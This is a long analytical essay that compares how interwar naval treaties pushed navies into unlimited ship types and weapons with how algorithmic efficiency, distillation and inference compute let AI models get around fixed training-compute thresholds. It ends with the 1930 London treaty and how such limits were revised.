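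Navies had been developing carriers for years before the treaty. When the delegates signed it, Britain already had *Argus* and *Furious* and was finishing *Eagle* and *Hermes*. The United States was about six weeks from commissioning *Langley*, a converted coal ship, and Japan was completing *Hōshō*. The treaty classed all of these as experimental and let their owners replace them at any age. Because of the treaty, navies got very large, fast carriers much sooner than legislatures would probably have paid for them otherwise. Few politicians would have voted for a new 33,000-ton carrier in 1922, when the type had hardly been tried.

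The limit on total tonnage later shaped the size of individual American carriers. According to MacDonald's *Carriers from the Keel* (1962), a history of the Navy's first purpose-built carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga* left 69,000 tons of the allowance, and in 1927 the General Board proposed building one 13,800-ton carrier in each of the next five years. Together the five would have used exactly the remaining tonnage.

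Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the Navy's aviation bureau, also argued for small carriers on military grounds. He held that several small carriers could keep more aircraft flying than the same tonnage in large ones. *Ranger*, the only ship of the five that Congress paid for, seemed to support his view. It could operate 75 aircraft, nearly as many as *Lexington*, on about two-fifths of the tonnage. But the Board had drawn up *Ranger*'s basic design before *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service, so the design did not draw on experience with those ships. Before *Ranger* was launched, the Board had decided that an effective carrier needed at least 20,000 tons.

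The US Navy then built *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* at 19,800 tons each and used most of the remaining tonnage for *Wasp*, at 14,700 tons. With *Ranger* at 14,500 tons and the two conversions counted as 66,000, the total came to 134,800 tons, 200 under the limit. *Wasp* was smaller than the Board thought wise because too little tonnage was left for a larger ship.

### *Ryūjō*

The treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Anything smaller did not count towards Japan's 81,000 tons, so the Japanese navy planned a carrier of 8,000. According to History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)*, the original design carried 24 aircraft, which the navy decided was too few to be useful. Its designers added a second hangar above the first without enlarging the hull. This doubled the number of aircraft to 48, of which the ship could operate 37, but it also left the ship weak and top-heavy.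 After the ship had been in service for a year, the navy had to remove guns and add ballast and wider bulges along its sides.

Japan laid down the carrier *Ryūjō* in November 1929, when carriers of 10,000 tons or less were exempt from the treaty limits. Five months later, long before she was finished, the London treaty redefined carriers to include ships of any size, so she counted toward Japan's carrier tonnage. *Ryūjō* was a poor carrier and is the clearest case of diversion, since nobody would have designed such a ship without the 10,000-ton exemption.

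The London treaty also created a loophole. Under the text that NavWeaps reproduces, a cruiser with a landing deck did not count as a carrier unless it was designed exclusively as one. The U.S. Navy's General Board sketched "flying deck cruisers", with guns at the front and a flight deck behind, but the navy never built one.

### Rebuilding the old battleships

The treaty limited battleships more tightly than any other class, but a country could add up to 3,000 tons to each one for protection against aircraft and submarines. In practice this meant thicker decks to resist bombs, and bulges, which are outer compartments along the sides that set off a torpedo before it reaches the main hull. With some exceptions for France and Italy, countries could not change the side armour or the number or calibre of the main guns.

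All the major navies used this allowance, and Japan used it most thoroughly. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* describes two rounds of work. The first began in 1924 with the battlecruiser *Haruna* and continued with its three sister ships. The navy thickened their decks and improved their underwater protection but did not change the engines, so the heavier ships became slower. In 1931 it reclassified the three still in front-line service as battleships. The second round followed the 1930 conference, where the powers agreed informally that rebuilding could go further. Japan then altered all ten of its capital ships so much that they were hard to recognise, and new engines raised the old battlecruisers' speed to about 30 knots.

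Navies had always updated their big ships during refits, but the treaty made rebuilding far more valuable. In 1914 an admiral with a ten-year-old battleship would have asked for a new one and moved the old one to the reserve. After 1922 he had to keep it for 20 years or more and make any improvements to the existing hull. Osprey Publishing doubts how much protection the work added, because the old layouts limited what designers could do. Japan still spent heavily on it, which suggests that its navy would have preferred new ships.

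### The *Deutschland* class

Germany worked around a different treaty, the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, which let it keep six armoured ships and replace them with new ones of no more than 10,000 tons. The treaty did not limit the replacements' guns. The victors expected Germany to build slow, heavily armed ships to defend its coast.

The German navy instead built three fast, long-range ships, *Deutschland*, *Admiral Scheer* and *Admiral Graf Spee*. Each had six 11-inch guns and diesel engines that gave her a range of about 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. Builders saved weight by welding much of the hull instead of riveting it, but the ships still exceeded 10,000 tons, as did many others of the period. An 11-inch shell weighs about 2.6 times as much as an 8-inch one, so a *Deutschland* could outgun any treaty cruiser. At about 28 knots she could also outrun nearly every battleship of the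 day.

No Washington power could have built Germany's *Deutschland* as a cruiser, because her guns made her a capital ship under the 1922 treaty. Germany had not signed that treaty, so only the Versailles limit applied, which capped her tonnage but not the size of her guns.

Three German ships of a nominal 10,000 tons helped to restart battleship building in Europe. The French were suspicious of them from the start, and a February 1929 report in Papers Past covered the French reaction under a headline about a "formidable new cruiser". France then used its right under the Washington treaty to build some new battleships early, and in 1932 laid down *Dunkerque*, a fast ship of 26,500 tons with eight 13-inch guns, to hunt the German ships. Italy answered with two battleships in 1934, and France replied with *Richelieu* in 1935, according to Naval Gazing.

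The design was less impressive in battle. In December 1939 *Graf Spee* met one British cruiser with 8-inch guns and two with 6-inch guns off the River Plate. She crippled the largest but took enough damage to run for Montevideo, where her captain scuttled her.

The Treaty of Versailles certainly caused the design of Germany's Deutschland-class ships. No navy free to choose would have put 11-inch guns on so small a hull. But the diesel engines and welding came from German industry and would have been available to any designer.

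### Japanese destroyers, torpedoes, submarines and aircraft

Japan accepted a limit of 60 per cent of American battleship tonnage and then looked for other ways to make up the difference. By the early 1930s the Americans had 15 capital ships to Japan's nine. In a war, the American fleet would have to cross the Pacific, and Japanese planners hoped to sink about six of the 15 on the way and fight the rest on equal terms near Japan. To do this without battleships, they chose weapons that the 1922 treaty did not limit.

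Naval competition extended to destroyers. At the end of the First World War, a typical British or American destroyer displaced 1,250 tons and carried 4-inch guns. In 1926 Japan laid down *Fubuki*, the first of 24 destroyers of about 1,700 tons, each with six 5-inch guns and nine torpedo tubes. They were the most powerful destroyers in the world when they appeared. The London treaty then limited the size and total tonnage of destroyers.

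The torpedo itself improved even more. An ordinary torpedo burned its fuel in compressed air, which is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, a gas that does not help fuel burn. Japanese engineers replaced the air with pure oxygen. The Type 93 torpedo, which entered service in the 1930s, carried about half a ton of explosive, could run 20 kilometres at nearly 50 knots, and left only a faint trail of bubbles to warn its target. The standard American destroyer torpedo of 1941 could run about 5.5 kilometres at 45 knots.

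The 60 per cent ratio gave the Japanese navy a strong reason to want oxygen torpedoes, but others without that reason were working on the same idea. Britain, at the top of the ratio, had already fitted *Nelson* and *Rodney* with torpedoes that ran on oxygen-enriched air. It later gave up on oxygen because of the danger of explosions, a problem that Japan took on and solved.

The treaty had even less apparent effect on submarine building. Japan laid down 45 submarines between November 1918 and April 1925, more than any other navy, and France laid down 23, according to Hansard in 1925. The war had shown how much damage submarines could do, and by the armistice builders were already making them as large as 2,000 tons. Japan's 1920 plan included 28 submarines and 32 destroyers as well as battleships, and the treaty cancelled only the battleships.

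Aircraft were the most important weapons the treaties left unlimited. A committee at the Washington conference considered limiting them and decided that this was impracticable, largely because a country could always turn a healthy civil aviation industry to war. After the 1930 treaty limited more of its ships, Japan's navy put more effort into bombers that could fly from island airfields. Its Type 96 bomber, which first flew in July 1935, had a range of more than 4,000 kilometres and could carry a torpedo. On 10 December 1941 bombers of this type and its successor sank the British capital ships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya, with the loss of three Japanese aircraft.

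The American B-17 bomber also made its first flight in July 1935. It was built for the US Army, which no naval treaty restricted. All-metal aircraft with powerful engines were arriving everywhere in the 1930s, as airlines and air forces paid for them. The treaties help to explain why a navy built long-range land-based bombers, but the progress that made those bombers possible was unrelated to warships.

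### Did the limits make navies more inventive?

John Kuehn, a military historian and former naval aviator, thinks the treaties helped the US Navy. In *Agents of Innovation*, a 2009 U.S. Naval Institute interview, he rejects the view of Samuel Eliot Morison, the Navy's semi-official historian of the Second World War, that the Washington treaty held the fleet back.

Kuehn's argument rests mostly on Article XIX, the ban on new bases in the western Pacific. American plans for war with Japan required the fleet to fight thousands of miles from home. Since it could not build bases there in advance, it had to learn to bring bases with it. The General Board therefore pushed for floating dry docks that ships could tow across the ocean, and for battleships and submarines that could go farther without refueling. In 1922 it also wrote a policy for the whole fleet, explicitly based on the treaty, which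 the Navy distributed to every ship. In Kuehn's account, these choices led to the fleet that crossed the Pacific island by island after 1941.

Pearlman (2010) goes too far in concluding, in the *Naval War College Review*, that Kuehn's book proves its case "hands down". Kuehn is persuasive about the floating docks, because planners had no particular reason to want them if they expected to use a finished base at Guam or Manila. Even here, though, Congress had shown little interest in paying for strong bases in the western Pacific before the treaty ruled them out, so Article XIX may only have made official what the Navy would have had to accept anyway. It did stop planners from hoping for such bases, which was probably useful.

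The case is much weaker for carriers. The Navy had nearly finished *Langley* before the treaty took effect, and by 1925 Admiral William Sims, a former commander of American naval forces in Europe, was calling the fast carrier "the capital ship of the future". Engines and airframes kept improving regardless of diplomacy. Kuehn denies that the Navy undervalued air power, but in 1930 members of the General Board were still telling Henry Stimson that they saw aircraft mainly as scouts and spotters. Moffett's bureau, the aircraft industry and the hulls of *Lexington* and *Saratoga* contributed more to carrier aviation than any lesson the Board drew from the limits.

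Money is another rival explanation. Hone and Mandeles's *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (1987) notes that the British, Japanese and American navies had to absorb new technology while coping with both treaties and smaller budgets, which makes it hard to attribute their innovations to any one of these pressures. For the Americans, the budget often mattered more than the treaty. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, found that naval planners adjusted to the treaty limits far more easily than to neglect by Congress. Krepon adds that in 1936 the Navy did not plan to reach its permitted strength until 1942. A limit that the Navy was years away from reaching cannot have forced it to innovate, although the limits on battleships and bases did bind throughout.

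The same treaties affected different navies differently, which is the best evidence against a general rule that limits make navies inventive. In an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, Dingman argues that the treaties, together with tight budgets, encouraged innovation in the American navy, but that in Britain they prolonged the Royal Navy's superiority and made its admirals more conservative. If limits alone made navies inventive, Japan's smaller allowance should have produced the most inventive navy. Japan did develop superb torpedoes and long-range bombers, but its leaders became so fixed on ratios and on one decisive battle that they neglected intelligence and defence against submarines. This left Japan's merchant ships almost undefended, and American submarines later destroyed most of them.

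### Missile launchers in 1972

The same thing happened with nuclear missiles half a century later. In the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,710, with 1,054 silos on land and 656 tubes in submarines. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and engineers had learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. By the late 1970s, 550 of the American land missiles carried three warheads each and 496 of the submarine missiles carried about ten. With one warhead on each of the rest, the same 1,710 launchers held roughly 7,300 warheads, more than four times as many as with one per missile. SALT I did not cause this change, since the United States had started deploying these missiles in 1970, two years before the agreement.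 Both sides knew about multiple warheads when they signed, and chose to count launchers rather than warheads, which satellites could not see.

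## What can replace training compute

Navies moved into cruisers, rebuilt battleships and better torpedoes because the treaties stopped them from building what they wanted most. AI developers are free to train past 10^26 operations, and they economise on training compute mainly because it costs so much. Better methods, the outputs of a stronger model and more computing at the time of use can each replace some of it. A model below a fixed threshold can then do things that used to require a model above it, whether or not its developer was trying to stay below.

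### Better methods and data

On a graph of ability against training operations, models built in the same way lie on a rising curve. When researchers find a better method or clean up the training text, the curve shifts left because each level of ability takes fewer operations. The efficiency gain is the factor by which the required operations fall. Multiplying training compute by the gain since a base year gives effective compute, which puts old and new models on one scale.

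Suppose training efficiency triples every year from 2023. A model trained in 2026 with 9 × 10^25 operations then has an effective compute 27 times as large, or about 2.4 × 10^27. Its developer would have needed 24 times California's threshold to get the same result with 2023 methods, yet the model is below the threshold.

The same rate gives the time before a result that once took C₁ operations takes only C₂:

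t = log(C₁ ÷ C₂) ÷ log(g)

where g is the efficiency gain per year. If g is 3, a result that took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 after 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years.

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models by how well they predicted text. It found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The study covered only the main training run, not later stages such as reinforcement learning, where developers have since made some of their largest gains.

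Newer estimates are mostly higher, and they disagree widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models on a common scale of ability by combining their scores on many tests, and its main method gives algorithmic progress of about 6 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development. For each level of ability, MIRI looked at models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained small models with old and new designs, projected the difference up to larger ones, and arrived at 2.23 times a year. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimate, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess, counting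 all stages of training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time until a 10^26 result takes 10^25 | Operations it takes after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23× | 2.9 years | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | about 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
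| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | 60× | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The high figures are fragile because they rest on a few pairs of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. The simpler explanation is that xAI had used more compute than it needed, since a fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 5^12, or 244 million, in a year. The statistical studies have a different weakness. The 2024 estimate assumed that every developer at a given date had equally good methods, and Ho accepts a critic's argument that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

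Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores far better on a broad test of general knowledge. Ho uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Threefold still looks like a sensible, cautious figure, and a regulator who relied on it would be more likely to see a threshold become outdated sooner than expected than later.

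More efficient training and cheaper chips together lower the cost of reaching the same result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 and would take about 1,000 two years later if training efficiency tripled each year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $170 million if the chips run at a third of peak speed and cost $2 an hour each. After two years at these rates, the same result would take a ninth of the operations at less than half the price per operation, or about $8.5 million.

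Meanwhile, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. More models therefore pass a fixed threshold each year, and the models below it also become more capable. A government would have to cut its threshold to a third each year to track a fixed level of ability, or raise it fivefold each year to cover only the largest training runs. Starting from 10^26, the two thresholds would be 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^27 after two years, a factor of 225 apart.

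### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match its teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. This requires access to those probabilities, which normally only the teacher's developer has. An outsider with an ordinary account can instead ask the teacher many questions and train the student on the written answers. People in the industry now call this distillation too.

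A student model learns faster from a teacher model's answers than from web text because the answers are clean, on topic and often set out step by step, while web text is uneven and mostly about other subjects. DistilBERT, an early small language model trained this way, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 40 per cent fewer weights and used 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with one teacher model, Alibaba's 235-billion-weight Qwen3. The teacher answered the same prompts twice, once directly and once with its reasoning written out. The researchers then trained student models of five sizes, all from Alibaba's earlier Qwen2.5 family, on one set of answers or the other. The main training set had 1.3 million examples, and they used 16 H100 chips. The table gives average scores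 out of 100.

| Weights in the student | Maths, written answers: taught by direct answers | Maths, written answers: taught by reasoning | General, multiple choice: taught by direct answers | General, multiple choice: taught by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
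| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |
| Teacher | 92.1 | 92.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 |

The largest student came within five points of a teacher 17 times its size on multiple choice, but was 17 points behind on written maths. Reasoning helped at almost every size, but it took more training compute because the reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times longer than the direct ones. On general multiple choice, a student with 7 billion weights trained on direct answers did about as well as one with 3 billion weights trained on reasoning, and took a fifth of the training compute. Including reasoning in only a quarter to a half of a student's examples gave most of the benefit.

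These costs mattered to the researchers but would hardly register against a legal threshold. Suppose the reasoning examples averaged 10,000 tokens, which is generous. Training the largest student on all 1.3 million would take

6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (1.3 × 10^10) ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 operations.

Alibaba had already trained that student on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.5 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Distillation therefore added less than a thousandth to the student's total.

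Boizard and colleagues compared two ways of learning from a teacher, so their experiment does not measure how much compute a teacher saves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, tries to measure that saving. Part of the evidence comes from students that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they did as well as ordinary models trained with at least a hundred times as much compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of postgraduate science, the saving was only severalfold, and small students did badly. The student with 32 billion weights scored 62 per cent, compared with 71.5 for R1, and the student with 1.5 billion scored 34, when guessing would give 25.

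Ho concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but not tenfold. The saving can be much larger for a developer who wants one narrow skill. This is a problem for safety rules, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack does not need a model with broad abilities.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes the companies taking billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used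 a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, to get round bans on Chinese customers, and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", but it cannot be the core in terms of computation. Ho thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. A model that uses 37 billion weights for each token, as R1 does, would need about 2.2 × 10^22 operations to train on all of them, which is less than 1% of the 4 × 10^24 that Epoch AI estimates R1 took. Distillation could still be central to the models' abilities, because a few billion well-chosen tokens may teach what trillions of ordinary ones do not. But the advisory does not compare a model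 trained with the American data to one trained without it.

It also gets dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, so the two models could have helped only with later versions.

In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), an unnamed American official calls distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Chinese officials defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. Reuters adds that its spread could weaken American limits on chip sales, since a developer short of chips can learn from models its rivals have already trained.

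The public evidence better supports those who see several factors. Chinese laboratories have made real advances of their own in training methods, and developers copy published ideas quickly without using anyone's outputs. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, in 2024. Ho also notes that a developer who wants a model to reason well across many settings generally has to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself. The borrowing also goes both ways. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on open Chinese models.

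However much distillation contributes to a rival's progress, it quickly makes estimates of that rival's position outdated. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those were general tests, so Amodei may still have been right about cyberattacks.

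### More computing for each answer

The simplest way to spend more at the time of use is to have the model try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The user still has to find the right answer among the 50, which is easy for a computer program with good tests and hard for a business plan. If nobody can check the answers, the user can take the most common one, but that helps only when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

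Long reasoning puts the extra computation into a single attempt. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and can start again if an approach fails. Each token takes another pass through the network, so a reply of 10,000 tokens requires about 20 times as much computation as one of 500. Developers use reinforcement learning to train the model to use the extra steps well.

Teams of agents combine the two. An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and reading the results before deciding what to do next. In a team, one copy might divide up a job, others work on the parts and another check the results. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that much of such a system's ability comes from the software around the model, with which a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent.

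Adding agents speeds up a job only to the extent that the work can be divided. If a tenth of the job has to be done in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents cannot finish it more than ten times faster than one. Phil Trammell makes a similar point about research in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Even with millions of automated researchers, progress may be limited by how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

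Longer reasoning also brings diminishing returns. Many experiments have found that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives a mathematical account of this pattern. Going from 10 to 100 times the original compute adds about as much accuracy as going from 1 to 10 times, but takes ten times as much additional compute.

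### What inference compute is worth in training compute

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra training compute would match the gain from reasoning. They plotted how the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models rose with training compute, then calculated how much GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, probably its reasoning version. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several pairs of models and three tests, the equivalent increase in training compute ranged from none to a hundredfold, with a central estimate of about tenfold.

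OpenAI probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute on o1 than on GPT-4o, but performance on these tests improved as if the training run had been ten times larger. A regulator who counted training operations would have seen only the small increase in compute.

Some of the extra computation came later, when people used the models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it reasoned at length. Ho and Berg found that about half of the gain for the Claude models came from the reasoning training and half from the extra computation per answer. A tenfold gain split evenly is two gains of roughly threefold, so 10 to 20 times more inference had about the same effect as 3 times more training. That tradeoff is poor for a company with hundreds of millions of users but excellent for somebody with a few hard questions.

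A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, needs 10^14 operations for a direct answer of 500 tokens and 1.5 × 10^15 for a reasoned answer with 15 times as many tokens. If the extra reasoning lets a developer train with 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, the 9 × 10^25 operations saved would cover the extra computation for about 64 billion longer answers. A service that handled a billion questions a day would use up the saving in about two months, while a small group that asked a million questions would use about 0.002% of it.

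Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that pace, an answer that now costs 10 to 20 times as much as a short one will fall to the short one's current price in one to two years.

But the exchange does not work for every task. Ho and Berg found essentially no gain on about a tenth of the tests they examined, including one that asks a model to work out where a photograph was taken. Reasoning models were also hardly better at writing fiction, and OpenAI reported little improvement in personal writing. The large gains came in mathematics, science and programming, where right answers are easy to recognise and therefore easy to train for. In the distillation experiment, the reasoning for wrong answers was one and a half to two times as long as the reasoning for right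 ones. When Boizard and colleagues cut off the longest attempts, accuracy fell enough to cancel the saving.

Running a model for longer is a better substitute for training compute in cyberattacks than in weapons design, the two uses that legislators worry about most. An attacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, so cyberattacks suit repeated attempts. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work that a model cannot check by thinking longer.

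Developers have already shifted some of their effort from the initial training run to later improvements. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less training compute on GPT-5 than on its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on reinforcement learning and similar work on a smaller model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were also under 10^26 operations. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come from what developers do after the initial training run, including letting models compute for longer, although larger initial runs still help.

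Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's planned rules, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. The three state laws also leave inference out of their compute totals. These rules still cover a model above the threshold when people use it, but heavy use of a model below the threshold does not bring it under them. Ansari illustrates the gap with an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly, and perhaps 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length. That hundredfold reduction is at the top of the range Ho and Berg measured, so it is possible but not typical. A tenfold reduction is enough to take a model from the American threshold down to the European one.

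### The case for still counting training compute

Training compute remains a good predictor of what a model can do. Epoch AI finds that, above 10^24 operations, each tenfold increase adds about 12 points on GPQA Diamond. A regulator with no other information about two models from the same year should first test the one trained with more compute.

Efficiency gains also help the developers who already have the most chips. If a new method makes everyone's training three times more efficient, a company with ten times its rival's compute keeps the same tenfold lead in effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Ho does not expect companies with less compute to invent better methods faster, because labs use most of their compute for experiments, and those with more chips can run more of them.

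Some methods help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. The combined gain from all the innovations studied is projected to exceed 20,000 times at 10^23 operations, mostly from the transformer and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of text. If that projection is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from larger training runs, and a developer limited to small runs would gain much less from the same ideas. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the projection extends 100,000 times beyond the tested range. Ho thinks better data also explains a good deal of the progress, and small developers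 can use better data as well as large ones can.

A threshold can therefore keep identifying the leaders if it moves with them. But it does not help a government worried about a fixed danger. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is still dangerous when another model is ten times better. Pistillo and colleagues give a partial answer in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, arguing that the developers with the most compute reach a dangerous ability first, and if they handle it responsibly, others have time to prepare defences before it spreads. That time is currently short. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

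Distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher with little compute, but someone must first train the teacher, and distillation cannot by itself produce abilities that no teacher has. The teacher's developer is likely to be over the threshold and therefore subject to the law, and it can watch for suspicious customers or keep its strongest model to itself. The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. These measures work only while the teacher stays on its developer's computers. Once a company publishes a strong model's weights, anybody can use it as a teacher without an account. A student that has caught up also gives its developer a better base for going further.

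Inference also needs chips, which can be counted. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) accepts that dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on large clusters that a government could already be watching. Barnett also warns that spreading training over many sites could make large runs harder to find, although it would not reduce the number of operations counted toward a threshold.

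The argument from chips is strong for a public service with hundreds of millions of users but much weaker for a small group. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s. Even a large team of agents needs relatively few chips. If 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, using the model with 100 billion active weights from the earlier example, together they need 10^17 operations a second. That takes 100 H100s at peak speed, or 1,000 at a tenth of it. At $2 an hour per chip, 1,000 chips would cost $48,000 a day.

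The 2023 American order covered chips as well as training runs. It required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, as Ansari describes in the earlier paper on hardware. A rule meant to detect that team of agents would need a threshold a hundred times lower, which far more data centres would exceed.

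## Changing the limit when it stops working

When effort moves into whatever a rule leaves out, the rule's makers can change the number, count more things, count something else or let the rule lapse. The naval powers did all four between 1930 and 1938. The AI thresholds are a few years old, and most changes to them were still proposals in December 2026.

### The London treaty of 1930

To end the competition in treaty cruisers, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London in April 1930 to cap total tonnage in the classes that the 1922 treaty had left uncapped. A cruiser with any gun above 6.1 inches counted as heavy and any other as light, though either kind could weigh up to 10,000 tons. The table gives the totals in tons of standard displacement.

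| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

Because each class had its own total, nobody had to settle how many tons of destroyer equalled a ton of cruiser, a problem the 1929 yardstick had failed to solve. The treaty also fixed the boundary between the two classes by limiting destroyers to 1,850 tons and guns of no more than 5.1 inches.

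Japan had sought 70 per cent of American strength in these classes. The American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Tsuneo Matsudaira negotiated a compromise that gave it 69.75 per cent overall but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. To soften this, the Americans agreed to finish their last heavy cruisers slowly. Only 15 of the 18 would be complete in 1935, so Japan would have 72.2 per cent in heavy cruisers that year, and its share would fall only after the next conference was due.

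Designers soon found gaps in the new limits. A light cruiser could be as big as a heavy one, so Japan built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States replied with the *Brooklyn* class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns on nearly 10,000 tons. Japan had also designed the *Mogamis*' gun mountings to take 8-inch guns later. It replaced the guns in 1939 and 1940, after the treaty had ended, and gained four heavy cruisers.

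Ships of 600 tons or less did not count towards any total. Japan put three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes on a torpedo boat with a nominal weight of 535 tons. One of these boats, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, and 100 of her 113 men died.

France and Italy refused to accept the new totals. According to Naval Gazing, both were developing ships that fell between destroyers and cruisers. France's largest destroyers weighed about 2,500 tons and had 5.5-inch guns, which would have made them cruisers under the treaty's definition. Britain did not want to be held to a fixed total while its neighbours built freely, so the treaty included an escalator clause. A party that felt threatened by an outsider's building could announce how much more tonnage it needed and why, and the other two could then increase theirs in proportion. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons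 of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

### Japan's notice of December 1934

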